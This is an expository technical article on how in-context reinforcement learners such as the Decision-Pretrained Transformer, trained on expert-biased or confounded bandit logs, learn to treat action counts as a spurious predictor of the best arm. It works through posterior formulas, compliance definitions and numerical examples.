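# Out-of-distribution failure of in-context learners trained on biased offline data, with spurious correlations in bandits

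## In-context decision-making and how it is trained

In-context reinforcement learning trains sequence models, the family of neural networks that includes language models, to make decisions. Researchers train a model once on records of past decisions and their outcomes from many different problems, then freeze its weights. In a new problem, the model reads a record of the actions tried so far and the resulting rewards, called the context, and outputs an action. The model adapts to the new problem only through this context.

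The training records are often other people's decisions. When most of them come from experts who already knew the right choice, a model can fit the records by learning that the most frequent action is the best one. That rule works on similar records but can fail when the new problems differ from the old ones, or when the model has to gather its own experience without an expert's choices to draw on. Statisticians call this link between frequency and quality a spurious correlation, and they call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution. The failure appears even in the multi-armed bandit, a problem small enough to work through by hand.

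### The multi-armed bandit

In a bandit problem, a player chooses from a fixed set of actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed mean that the player does not know. A task is one set of these means. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the field back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson.

Take three arms, A, B and C, with mean rewards 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Arm C is the best, so every pull of B loses 0.2 in expectation and every pull of A loses 0.4. Regret is the sum of these losses over all rounds:

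$$\text{regret} = \sum_{k} \left(\mu_{a^*} - \mu_{a_k}\right)$$

Here $\mu_{a^*}$ is the mean of the best arm and $\mu_{a_k}$ is the mean of the arm pulled in round $k$. A player who pulls A and B ten times each and pulls C in the other 80 of 100 rounds has a regret of 6. Choosing at random for 100 rounds gives an expected regret of 20.

The player sees only the rewards of the arms they pull. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) therefore describes gathering information (exploration) and collecting reward (exploitation) as competing goals. Suppose the player pulls each arm once and gets a reward of 0.2 from A, 0.6 from B and 0.4 from C. If the player then always picks the arm with the highest average, they will pull B. B's average will drift towards its true mean of 0.5, which is still above the unlucky 0.4 from C, so the player may never try C again.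 In that case, regret grows by 0.2 in every remaining round.

Four standard rules handle this uncertainty differently, and most of the experiments on in-context learners use them as baselines. The table applies them to an invented log of 114 pulls from the same three arms.

| Arm | True mean | Pulls | Average reward | UCB score | LCB score | Thompson sampling picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
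| A | 0.3 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.63 | −0.01 | about 1% of the time |
| B | 0.5 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | about 24% |
| C | 0.7 | 4 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.12 | about 75% |

The empirical-mean rule chooses the arm with the highest average reward. On this log it correctly chooses C, but based on only four noisy pulls.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, and the bonus shrinks as the player pulls that arm more. The table uses the score $\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{1/n_a}$, where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average reward of arm $a$ and $n_a$ is the number of times it has been pulled. An arm can score highly because its average reward is high or because the player has hardly tried it. If arm C turned out to give low rewards, a few more pulls would lower its score.

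The lower confidence bound rule (LCB) subtracts the same term. It suits a player who must choose from a finished log without collecting more data, since it avoids arms whose good average might be luck. Here it wrongly picks B, because B has been pulled a hundred times. LCB tends to work well on logs left by competent people, because the arms they pulled often are usually good.

Thompson sampling starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the arms' possible mean rewards, and updates it after each reward to get a posterior. In every round it draws a mean for each arm from the posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The probability of pulling an arm therefore equals the posterior probability that it is the best. The percentages in the table assume a normal prior with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12 and reward noise with standard deviation 0.3. According to *Can large language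 models explore in-context?* (2024), both UCB and Thompson sampling keep regret in online play close to the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee.

### Training on logged tasks

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed obtaining such a rule by training instead of designing it. Their model, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), uses the transformer, the network architecture behind current language models. The version in their bandit experiments was far smaller than those models, with four layers.

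To make one training example, the researchers draw a task at random, which in a bandit means drawing a mean reward for each arm. A logging policy then pulls arms in that task, and the record of each action and its reward becomes the context. The logging policy can be almost anything, such as random pulls, an expert's demonstrations, or a learning algorithm. The researchers then label the example with the arm that has the highest true mean, which they know in a simulation. Where nobody knows the best arm, Lee and colleagues suggest running a reliable bandit algorithm on each training task to find it.

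The label does not depend on the actions in the context. If a random policy pulled B a hundred times in a task where C is best, the label is still C.

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the model $M_\theta$ so that it gives high probability to the label:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log M_\theta\left(a^* \mid D_j\right)$$

$D_j$ stands for the first $j$ action-reward pairs of the context and $a^*$ for the label. The quantity inside the sum is the negative log-likelihood, which grows as the model gives the label less probability. For the log in the table, the loss is 0.29 if the model puts 0.75 on C, 1.10 if it spreads its probability evenly, and 3.00 if it puts 0.05 on C. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this log-likelihood, or a variant of it, as the typical objective for supervised pretraining in the field.

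Because the sum runs over every length $j$, one log of 500 pulls yields 500 predictions of the same label, which the transformer produces in a single pass. Each action-reward pair enters as one unit of input, and the output at position $j$ depends only on the pairs up to $j$. Training therefore teaches the model what to output both after three pulls, when little is certain, and after three hundred. With no pairs, its output amounts to a prior over which arm is best.

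This objective leads to an exploring algorithm even though it contains no exploration term. Among all the training tasks that could have produced exactly the log in the table, C is the best arm in about three quarters and B in about a quarter. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these frequencies, which are the posterior probabilities that Thompson sampling uses. Sampling an action from a perfectly trained DPT is therefore equivalent to Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues prove this under two main assumptions. The model must fit the training distribution exactly, and the logs must be unconfounded (in their word, "compliant"), so that the logged actions depend only on the recorded history and never on hidden knowledge of the task. Under the second assumption, the hundred pulls of B in the example carry no information beyond the hundred rewards they produced.

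### The best arm or the next action as label

A year before DPT, *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a different label, the next action of a learning algorithm. Laskin, Wang and colleagues ran an ordinary learning algorithm on many tasks, saved its whole history in each, and trained a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from that history. When the algorithm is UCB, each history starts with pulls spread across the arms and ends with pulls mostly of one arm. To predict both phases well, the transformer must reproduce how UCB moves from one to the other.

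Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, put Algorithm Distillation and DPT in one framework by separating the algorithm that collects the context from the algorithm that supplies the labels. In Algorithm Distillation, the same algorithm does both. In DPT, the labels come from an expert with access to the task itself. They also describe a compromise, approximate DPT, whose labels are estimates of the best arm made from the complete log, including the part that is not yet in the model's context when it predicts.

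Algorithm Distillation doesn't need to know the best arm, but its logs must record an algorithm as it learns. DPT can use contexts from random pulls, but it needs the best arm, or a good estimate of it, for every training task. DPT's performance is not limited by that of the algorithm that produced the logs. Lee and colleagues showed this with linear bandits, in which each arm has a fixed list of features and the mean reward is a weighted sum of them. They trained DPT on logs from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored the features. The resulting model did much better than that algorithm and nearly as well as LinUCB, a specialised algorithm that receives the features as input.

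Laskin and colleagues ran an early test of what a model can learn from expert logs, using a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls per task. The reward was under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. The distilled UCB learner did nearly as well as UCB on the altered tasks. The same model trained only on expert trajectories beat random guessing on familiar tasks but did not learn them reliably, and it failed on the altered ones. Laskin and colleagues argue that expert data contain no learning for the model to imitate, because an expert who goes straight to the right arm leaves no example of how to search for it.

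### Offline and online deployment

Offline deployment is one of two ways to use a trained model on a new task. The model reads a context that someone else has already collected and picks an action. Lee and colleagues choose the arm to which the model gives the highest probability and measure suboptimality, the gap in mean reward between the best arm and the chosen arm.

In online deployment, the context starts empty. In each round, the model outputs its probabilities, the experimenter draws an action from them, and the action and its reward are added to the context. Performance is measured by regret summed over all rounds. Drawing at random produces exploration, since an arm with a 24% chance of being the best still gets about a quarter of the pulls until the rewards change that probability. After the first round, all the actions in the model's context were drawn from its own earlier outputs.

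### The 2023 bandit experiment

Lee and colleagues tested DPT on bandits with five arms. They drew each arm's mean uniformly between 0 and 1 and gave the rewards normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Contexts ran to 500 pulls. For each log, they mixed a random set of action frequencies with extra weight on one randomly chosen arm. Some logs therefore covered the arms fairly evenly while others consisted almost entirely of one arm, but which arm was favoured did not depend on which was best. They used 100,000 samples, a fifth of them for validation, and evaluated the model on 200 test tasks.

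On offline contexts like those in its training data, DPT chose clearly better arms than the empirical-mean rule and LCB, and it matched Thompson sampling. LCB's poor result is little evidence against caution in general, because these logs favoured bad arms as often as good ones and Lee and colleagues did not expect LCB to do well on them. Online, the same model, with unchanged weights, matched the regret of UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 rounds, although its training had included no online play.

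Lee and colleagues then tested DPT on tasks that differed from its training tasks. When they varied the standard deviation of the noise from the training value of 0.3, DPT was about as robust as Thompson sampling, offline and online. When they replaced the normally distributed rewards with Bernoulli rewards, which are either 0 or 1, DPT still performed strongly in both settings. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than the details of its training rewards. However, its training logs were random and varied by construction. Lee and colleagues also trained a second model on logs biased towards the best arm, and it came to behave differently.

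A model can also match the regret of Thompson sampling without being a posterior sampler. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether DPT is one. In a bandit with normal or Bernoulli rewards, the posterior depends on the log only through the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm, so they altered contexts in ways that preserve these totals. In one test they sorted the action-reward pairs by reward, and in another they replaced an arm's individual rewards with their average plus noise that cancels out. A true posterior sampler would give the same probabilities before and after. DPT's probabilities shifted systematically in every test, across normal, Bernoulli and linear bandits, both offline and online. Each test used 5,000 contexts.

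Chen and colleagues then rebuilt the network so that the order of the pairs could not affect it, but the model still failed the replacement test. With thousands of contexts, the test can detect quite small deviations, so failing it does not mean that the model decides badly. One of their variants of DPT closely matched the regret of Thompson sampling on normal bandits while violating the conditions for posterior sampling. Good regret on familiar tasks therefore does not show that the model has learned a correct posterior. A model that only approximates the posterior on its training contexts is not guaranteed to approximate it on others.

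### Where training and deployment can differ

Lee and colleagues list three sources of mismatch. The first is the query state. In problems with states, such as positions in a maze, the model receives the current state along with the context, and its own actions may lead it to states that were rare in training. This source doesn't apply to bandits, which have only one state. The second is the distribution of tasks, which may differ between training and testing, as in the trials with new noise levels and Bernoulli rewards. The third is the contexts, which can differ even when the tasks do not, and are especially likely to differ online, where the model collects them itself.

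They expected a DPT trained on sufficiently diverse data to tolerate these mismatches to some extent. Yang and Chen (2025) state in *In-Context Curiosity* that DPTs generalise well only from diverse, exploratory data, and that models trained on biased data pick up spurious correlations that fail on unfamiliar tasks, even in simple bandits. The 2023 experiment used diverse data by design, with logs that favoured arms at random. Logs from working systems rarely arise that way. It is an open question what a model learns from them in place of the posterior, and whether the difference will show up on new tasks or in contexts produced by its own choices.

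## What makes an offline dataset biased

A log may be called "biased" because it is narrow or because it is confounded. It is narrow if a few arms take most of the pulls, which leaves little evidence about the others, and confounded if the choice of arms depended on knowledge of the task that the log does not record. The two often occur together, because an expert who knows the best arm will mostly pull that arm. Yang and Chen use the single phrase "limited or biased data" to explain why DPTs fail. But a log can have either property without the other. The table illustrates this with four logging policies for a three-armed bandit, giving the expected pulls of arms A, B and C in a log of 150 pulls.

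| Logging policy | Pulls when C is best | Pulls when A is best | Narrow? | Confounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks arms uniformly at random | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 | no | no |
| Favours B in every task | 10, 130, 10 | 10, 130, 10 | yes | no |
| Leans slightly towards the best arm | 40, 40, 70 | 70, 40, 40 | no | yes |
| Leans heavily towards the best arm | 10, 10, 130 | 130, 10, 10 | yes | yes |

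Nobody can tell from a single log whether it is confounded. A log with 130 pulls of B could come from the second policy in any task, or from the fourth policy in a task where B is best. Distinguishing the two policies requires comparing logs across tasks.

The last two rows correspond to the training data of Yang and Chen. Their logging policy puts a weight $w$ on the best arm and spreads the rest at random over all three arms. They call the dataset with $w = 0.2$ "ideal" and the one with $w = 0.8$ "tricky". The ideal dataset covers every arm well, but it is still confounded, since the best arm gets 70 of 150 pulls on average and each of the others gets 40. The tricky dataset also has longer logs and a fixed, low level of reward noise. Comparing the two therefore cannot separate the effects of narrow coverage and confounding.

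*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) lists poor coverage, hidden causes and differences between the training and deployment settings as three separate challenges that commonly occur together. More pulls of the neglected arms would fix poor coverage. When hidden causes confound the log, however, more data from the same policy makes the problem worse, because each further pull reveals more about the hidden information the policy used to choose arms.

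### How the logging policy enters the prediction

The posterior probabilities that a perfectly trained DPT outputs can depend on the logging policy. Let $T(\tau)$ be the probability that the researchers draw task $\tau$ for training. In round $i$ the logging policy $\pi$ picks an arm $a_i$. It may use the record so far, $D_{i-1}$, and it may also use knowledge of the task. The arm then pays a reward $r_i$ with probability $R_\tau(r_i \mid a_i)$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each task after a complete log $D$:

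$$P(\tau \mid D) \;\propto\; T(\tau) \;\times\; \prod_i R_\tau(r_i \mid a_i) \;\times\; \prod_i \pi(a_i \mid D_{i-1}; \tau)$$

The sign $\propto$ means that one still has to divide the right-hand side by its sum over all tasks. The probability that arm $a$ is the best is then the total probability of the tasks in which it is:

$$P(a^* = a \mid D) \;=\; \sum_{\tau \,:\, a^*(\tau) = a} P(\tau \mid D)$$

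The first factor in the upper formula is the prior, which measures how common the task is in training. The product of the $R_\tau$ terms measures how well the task explains the rewards. The product of the $\pi$ terms is the probability that the logging policy would have chosen these arms in that task.

Suppose now that the policy uses only the record. The product of the $\pi$ terms then has the same value $c$ for every task, and it cancels:

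$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{T(\tau)\,\prod_i R_\tau(r_i \mid a_i)\; c}{\sum_{\tau'} T(\tau')\,\prod_i R_{\tau'}(r_i \mid a_i)\; c} = \frac{T(\tau)\,\prod_i R_\tau(r_i \mid a_i)}{\sum_{\tau'} T(\tau')\,\prod_i R_{\tau'}(r_i \mid a_i)}$$

The formula compares different tasks as explanations of the same log, so it doesn't matter that the value of $c$ can differ greatly between logs.

If the policy does use knowledge of the task, the action factor stays in the posterior. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. An observer who doesn't know sees the expert reach for box 1. The action factor is 1 if the prize is in box 1 and 0 if it is in box 2, so the observer can be certain where the prize is before the box is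 open. Ortega and colleagues also write out the posterior without the action factor, which is correct when whoever chose the box didn't know where the prize was. Choosing box 1 then leaves the odds even, and the observer can only learn where the prize is by seeing what is in the box.

A DPT trained on confounded logs learns to treat the expert's choices as evidence about the best arm. This is correct on the training data, where a model that ignored those choices would have a higher training loss. But the choices lose their value as evidence when someone less well informed makes them.

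### When the logging policy makes no difference

Lee and colleagues state the condition for cancellation in their Definition 6.1. They call a distribution of logs compliant if every action is conditionally independent of the task, given the current state and the earlier part of the log. A bandit has only one state, so the condition becomes

$$\pi(a_i \mid D_{i-1}; \tau) = \pi(a_i \mid D_{i-1}) \quad \text{for every round } i \text{ and every task } \tau.$$

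The condition applies only to the actions in the context, so a label that comes from knowledge of the task doesn't make a log confounded.

Their Proposition 6.4 follows from the cancellation above. Suppose two training sets have the same tasks and labels, but their logs come from different policies. If both sets of logs are unconfounded and have the same support, meaning that the same logs are possible under both, then any given context implies the same probabilities for the best arm in both training sets. The proof applies the cancellation to each set, which gives the same posterior over tasks and therefore the same sum over tasks that share a best arm. In theory, then, a DPT trained on random pulls and one trained on the histories of a good bandit algorithm end up as the same model. The proposition does not cover expert-biased logs, and Lee and colleagues offer this as part of the reason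 why their second model, trained on such logs, behaved differently.

The result requires the supports to match because the training data define no probability for a context that could never occur in them. If no training log contains a pull of C, for example, the formula does not apply to a context that does. Uniformly random pulls can produce any sequence of arms. So can Thompson sampling with a normal prior, since every arm has some chance of selection in every round, and Lee and colleagues rely on this fact when they apply their theory to its logs. UCB's logs are also unconfounded, since its actions depend only on the record, but it always picks the arm with the highest score. Apart from ties, its logs therefore never contain a pull of a lower-scoring arm. A DPT trained only on UCB logs would encounter contexts with such pulls as soon as it drew its own actions at random.

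The step from equal probabilities to equal models also needs an exact fit for every context. Lee and colleagues call their justification for assuming this "cursory". They cite a bound for a finite set $F$ of candidate models, one of which is exactly right. With $N$ training examples, the expected squared error of the best-fitting model is at most

$$\frac{8 \log(|F|/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The expectation runs over training contexts, so the model can be badly wrong on contexts that are possible but rare. This is where narrow logs do their damage even when they are unconfounded, and the ratio with which Lin and colleagues measure the mismatch can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

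Lee and colleagues take the term "compliant" from Jin, Yang and Wang's *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), but use it differently. In the earlier paper, a bandit log is compliant if each reward follows the chosen arm's true reward distribution and depends on the past only through the choice of arm. The actions can be chosen in any way, even adversarially. That paper also considers one fixed task, so whether the actions reveal the task doesn't matter. An expert's log is compliant under this definition but not under Lee and colleagues', so a guarantee for "compliant" data may or may not cover expert logs, depending on which definition it uses.

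Jin and colleagues use "spurious correlation" differently too. They mean that an arm with very few pulls can have a high average by luck, so a rule that picks the highest average will tend to select such arms. This can happen in any log with uneven coverage, whether or not the logged actions depended on hidden knowledge.

### Cases that test the definition

Thompson-sampling histories are unconfounded, even though most of the later pulls go to the best arm. The algorithm computes its probabilities from earlier rewards by the same rule in every task. An observer can therefore guess the best arm fairly well from the actions alone, but the actions add no further information once the observer also sees the rewards.

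This holds only if the record is complete. Suppose an engineer saves only the last 50 rounds of a 500-round history to reduce storage. The excerpt is confounded, even though the full history is not, because its first pulls were responses to missing rewards that depended on the task.

Shuffling has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues shuffled the contexts in their basic bandit experiments, which is harmless when pulls don't depend on the rewards. They kept their Thompson-sampling logs in order because order matters there, and the posterior formula shows why. Shuffling keeps the same pulls and rewards, so the action factor still cancels for a complete log. But a DPT also learns to predict from every prefix of the log, and the first pull in a shuffled log might come from round 400, when the algorithm had nearly settled on an arm.

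In the 2023 experiment, Lee and colleagues generated each log with a policy that favoured one randomly chosen arm, giving it an extra weight of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. About a tenth of the logs have a weight of 1 and so contain only that arm. The logs don't record the favoured arm or its weight, so the policy depends on hidden information. It is still unconfounded, because that information is unrelated to the task. The earlier choices of arm don't help to predict which arm has the highest average reward, although they do help to predict the next choice.

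To produce expert-biased logs, Lee and colleagues changed one step of this procedure by putting the extra weight on the best arm. Each of the five arms is the best one equally often, so each gets a fifth of all pulls under either procedure, and a tally of pulls over the whole dataset would not show the change.

The first pull of each log is more informative. The record is still empty, so Definition 6.1 requires this pull to be independent of the task. With the random-arm recipe, it falls on the best arm in 20% of logs. With the expert-biased recipe, where the average weight is 0.55, it does so in 0.55 + 0.45/5 = 64% of logs. A dataset can pass this check and still be confounded, for example if the expert opens every log with one pull of each arm.

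Pooling logs can also cause confounding. Suppose a company runs a cautious bandit algorithm on some tasks and a bold one on others, and a manager who knows the tasks chooses the algorithm for each. Each algorithm selects arms using only its own record of pulls and rewards. But the pattern of pulls indicates which algorithm was running, so it reflects some of what the manager knew about the task. If the manager instead chose the algorithm for each task by coin toss, the pooled data would be unconfounded.

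An expert who knows the best arm violates the definition, and so does one who only tends to choose it, because the action factor still varies between tasks. Ortega and colleagues note that their argument for experts who always choose correctly also applies to experts whose choices are partly random.

Expertise does not by itself confound a dataset. Suppose an expert knows from long experience that B is the best arm in 60% of tasks and always starts with B. The log is unconfounded because the expert behaves the same way in every task before seeing a reward. If the expert instead played the same machine yesterday and nobody recorded the results, today's log is confounded. Adding yesterday's results to the log would remove the confounding. Ortega and colleagues make a related point about settings with rich observations, where the record may be enough to identify the task, in which case the actions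 add little information about it.

A researcher who wants examples of good behaviour may keep only the logs with a high total reward. Whether this filtering causes confounding depends on how much of each log the model reads.

A simple example has two arms, A and B, and two equally likely tasks. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. In one task, the probability of a 1 is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and in the other the probabilities are swapped. The logging policy tosses a coin to choose an arm and pulls it three times, so the choice of arm is completely unconfounded. The researcher then discards every log with a total reward below 2.

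Suppose a log shows that the policy pulled A three times and received rewards of 0, 1 and 1. These rewards have probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 if A is the better arm and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 if it is the worse one, so the posterior probability that A is better is 80%. The filter doesn't change this posterior, because the complete log already shows that it passes.

Given only the first pull, in which A paid 0, the probability that A is the better arm is 20% without the filter but 80% with it, because the filter keeps such a log only if the next two pulls both paid. A DPT trained on every prefix of these logs would learn to favour an arm after seeing it fail. The first-pull check also reveals the problem, since the coin toss picked the better arm in half of the original logs but in about 90% of those the researcher kept.

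The result for complete logs also assumes that the researcher applies one threshold to a common pool. If the researcher instead keeps sampling in each task until one log passes, so that every task contributes equally, the formula gains a factor of one divided by the probability of passing in that task. This factor generally differs between tasks, and when it does, even the posterior for the complete log changes.

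Ortega and colleagues raise the same objection to models that act by conditioning on a desired total reward. The total depends on the hidden task, so conditioning on a high total before acting introduces a false assumption about the task.

### Hidden causes that change from round to round

Confounding usually means something else in causal inference. Liao and colleagues define an unmeasured confounder as a hidden factor that affects both the logged action and the reward or state that follows. In their example, unrecorded road or weather conditions affect both whether a driver brakes and whether there is an accident. Such a factor can take a new value in every round.

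Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a bandit of this kind. A casino has two slot machines whose payout rates depend on whether the player is drunk and whether the machine is blinking. Each condition holds half the time, and neither is recorded in the log. The casino has studied its customers and set the rates so that players always choose the worse machine. Sober players choose a machine that pays out 10% of the time, while the other would pay out 50%. For drunk players, the rates are 20% and 40%.

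In a log of ordinary play, players win 15% of the time on each machine. When state inspectors assign players to machines at random, players win 30% of the time on each. The average reward in the log is therefore a wrong estimate of what a machine pays when the player's inclination doesn't determine which machine they play, and a longer log only brings the average closer to 15%. Medical records can be biased in the same way. If physicians prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients who would have recovered anyway, the drug will look more effective in their records than it is.

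In an expert-biased log, the hidden factor is the task itself, which stays the same in every round. The expert's knowledge affects how often each arm is pulled but not the reward from a pull, so each arm's average reward is still a sound estimate of its mean. For rewards with normal noise of variance 1, Jin and colleagues show that this average is normally distributed around the true mean, with variance $1/N(a)$ after $N(a)$ pulls.

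That formula is exact when the choice of arm doesn't depend on earlier rewards, as in the expert-biased recipe. Thompson sampling and UCB do use earlier rewards, and they tend to abandon an arm after unluckily low ones, so the averages of abandoned arms are somewhat too low. The error shrinks as pulls accumulate, and the reward factor in the posterior formula remains correct.

The two definitions of compliance classify the casino log and the expert's log in opposite ways. The casino log violates the condition of Jin and colleagues, because the recorded rewards don't follow the rates that the machines pay under random assignment. It satisfies a literal reading of Definition 6.1, since the players' inclinations would be the same whatever rates the casino had set. Lee and colleagues exclude it by separately assuming that each recorded reward comes from the task's own reward distribution for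 the chosen arm. The expert's log satisfies that assumption but violates Definition 6.1. Filtered logs can violate both. In the three-pull example, the worse arm has a true mean of 0.2, but its average is at least 2/3 in every log that passes the filter.

The terminology also obscures this difference. Ortega and colleagues call the hidden task a confounder, but they state in a footnote that the errors they study are unrelated to those from observational confounding.

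In the casino, a model cannot tell from the averages in the log what either machine pays under random assignment. That takes an experiment or further knowledge of the hidden conditions. In an expert's log, the rewards alone are enough to identify the best arm if every arm has enough pulls, and the empirical-mean rule would find it without knowing who chose the arms. If a DPT trained on expert-biased logs picks the wrong arm from such a context, the error comes from the weight it learned to give to the actions, not from a lack of reward data.

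## How action counts become a spurious predictor of the best arm

The weight a model should give to the logged actions depends on which policy chose them. For a simple logging policy, one can calculate this weight exactly and compare it with the weight the rewards should get.

### What a single pull reveals

Take a bandit with three arms. In each round, the logging policy pulls the best arm with probability $w$ and otherwise picks one of the three arms at random. Yang and Chen generate their logs this way, provided that their policy redraws its random part in every round, as their formula indicates. The best arm then gets each pull with probability $w + (1-w)/3$, and either of the others gets it with probability $(1-w)/3$. The ratio of these probabilities is

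$$\frac{w + (1-w)/3}{(1-w)/3} = 1 + \frac{3w}{1-w}$$

Before considering the reward, each pull of B multiplies the odds that B rather than C is the best arm by 13 in the tricky dataset, where $w$ is 0.8, and by 1.75 in the ideal dataset, where $w$ is 0.2. Each pull of C divides the odds by the same factor, so only the difference in pulls matters. If B has three more pulls than C, the odds at $w = 0.8$ are multiplied by 13³, or about 2,200.

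A model could exploit this without reading any rewards. At $w = 0.8$, copying a single logged action gives the best arm 86.7% of the time, and choosing the most frequent of three logged actions gives it 96% of the time. At $w = 0.2$, copying one action works only 46.7% of the time, not much better than the 33.3% from guessing at random. But in a log of 150 pulls at $w = 0.2$, the most frequent arm is the best one more than 99% of the time, so counting actions works even on the ideal dataset if the logs are long enough.

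### Actions compared with rewards

We can measure the evidence from an observation in nats by taking the natural logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds. At $w = 0.8$, a pull of the best arm multiplies the odds by 13, so it provides ln 13, or 2.56 nats, of evidence.

To put the rewards on the same scale, suppose that only two tasks are possible. In one of them C has a mean reward of 0.7 and B a mean of 0.4, and in the other the two means are swapped. Arm A has a mean of 0.1 in both. The rewards have normal noise with variance 0.1, as in the tricky dataset. If C is the best arm and pays a reward $r$, the evidence in its favour is

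$$\frac{(r - 0.4)^2 - (r - 0.7)^2}{2 \times 0.1}$$

which averages $0.3^2 / 0.2 = 0.45$ nats. Individual rewards are also unreliable. Because of the noise, about 32% of them favour the wrong task.

Comparing 2.56 with 0.45 slightly overstates the actions' advantage, because the expert policy sometimes pulls the wrong arm, and each pull of B then subtracts 2.56 nats. Averaged over all rounds at $w = 0.8$, the actions provide 2.05 nats per pull. The rewards provide 0.42, since pulls of A don't help to distinguish the two tasks. At $w = 0.2$ and the same noise, the rewards provide more than the actions, 0.33 nats compared with 0.11. However, noise variances in the ideal dataset range from 0.1 to 1.0, and above about 0.3 the actions again provide more nats.

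The information a reward provides depends on how noisy it is and how far apart the arms are. If the gap between B and C were 0.1 instead of 0.3, a reward would provide only 0.05 nats. An action would provide as much information as before, because this expert knows the best arm however small the gap is. Counting actions therefore has its largest advantage on the tasks that are hardest to solve from rewards.

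The effect on a model's decisions depends on the logs it trained on. Suppose C is the best arm, and someone who knows nothing about the task pulls B four times and C twice, getting average rewards that happen to equal the true means. Together, the six rewards provide 2.70 nats of evidence in favour of C. The table shows the probability that a perfectly trained model would give to C after training on each of three kinds of logs, all with noise variance 0.1.

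| Training logs | Evidence from rewards | Evidence from counts | Probability given to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded | 2.70 nats for C | none | 94% |
| Expert-biased, $w = 0.2$ | 2.70 nats for C | 1.12 nats for B | 83% |
| Expert-biased, $w = 0.8$ | 2.70 nats for C | 5.13 nats for B | 8% |

The right answer is 94%, because these choices carry no information about the task. The model trained at $w = 0.2$ is underconfident but still picks C. The model trained at $w = 0.8$ picks B, even though it read all six rewards correctly.

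### Why training favours counting

The effect on the training loss is largest at the start of a log. Before the first pull, a model can only spread its probability evenly over the three arms, which gives a loss of ln 3, or 1.10. At $w = 0.8$, seeing which arm the expert pulled first reduces the average loss to 0.49. No single reward could reduce it as much. With means uniform between 0 and 1, as in Yang and Chen's experiments, the average loss would still be 0.87 even if the first reward revealed the exact mean of a randomly chosen arm. At $w = 0.2$, the first action reduces the loss only to 1.06.

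After ten pulls at $w = 0.8$, a model that only counts actions has an average loss of about 0.001, so using the rewards as well could reduce its loss by at most that much. In a long log, nearly all of the contexts that contribute to the training loss have more than ten pulls. Once a network has learned to count, using the rewards would therefore reduce its loss very little except in the first few rounds. Counting is also simpler, since it needs only a tally for each arm, while using the rewards requires averaging them for each arm and allowing for noise.

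A model that fitted the training data perfectly would still give the rewards their proper weight, as in the table. Real networks fit imperfectly, and one that ignored the rewards after the tenth pull would do almost as well on the training data. Yang and Chen attribute the poor transfer of DPTs trained on biased data to spurious correlations, but they don't define the term or test whether their models count actions. The arithmetic makes counting a plausible explanation of their results. Testing it would require changing the counts in a context while holding the average rewards fixed.

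### DPT and DPT-Exp

The closest thing to a controlled test is a comparison of two models that Lee and colleagues trained on five-armed bandits, with the same number of examples and passes through the data. The training logs differ only in which arm gets extra weight, a random one for the ordinary DPT and the best one for DPT-Exp. Any systematic difference in behaviour should therefore come from the link between the action counts and the best arm.

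Lee and colleagues tested both models offline on new logs with an expert share of 0%, 50% or 100%. At 0% the arm frequencies are random and unrelated to the rewards. At 50% the best arm gets 60% of the pulls on average, and at 100% it gets all of them. Lee and colleagues report that DPT still resembled Thompson sampling, while DPT-Exp behaved similarly to LCB and did very well.

The advantage of DPT-Exp is clearest on fully expert logs, which contain hundreds of rewards from one arm and none from the other four. Suppose the logged arm has a mean of 0.6. For a model that treats the choice of arm as uninformative, the probability that all four unseen arms are worse is 0.6⁴, or 13%, so each unseen arm has about a 22% probability of being the best. A perfectly trained DPT would switch to an unseen arm whenever the logged arm's mean was below 0.67. This would happen in about 13% of tasks, and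 it would always be a mistake because the logged arm is always the best one in this test. DPT-Exp keeps choosing the logged arm because it has learned from its training logs that an arm with all the pulls is the best one.

Its training also taught it to distrust neglected arms. The expert weight $\omega$ in Lee and colleagues' recipe is at least 0.1, so in a long log the best arm almost never has less than a tenth of the pulls. For a log long enough to fix the share $s_a$ of each arm, the shares alone imply

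$$P(a^* = a \mid \text{shares}) \;\propto\; \sum_{\omega \le s_a} (1-\omega)^{-4}$$

where the sum runs over the weights 0.1, 0.2 and so on that do not exceed the arm's share. The power of −4 appears because a larger expert weight squeezes the random frequencies of the five arms into a smaller range, which makes any particular combination within that range more likely. If the arms have 45%, 28%, 17%, 6% and 4% of the pulls, their probabilities of being the best are 74%, 19%, 7%, 0 and 0.

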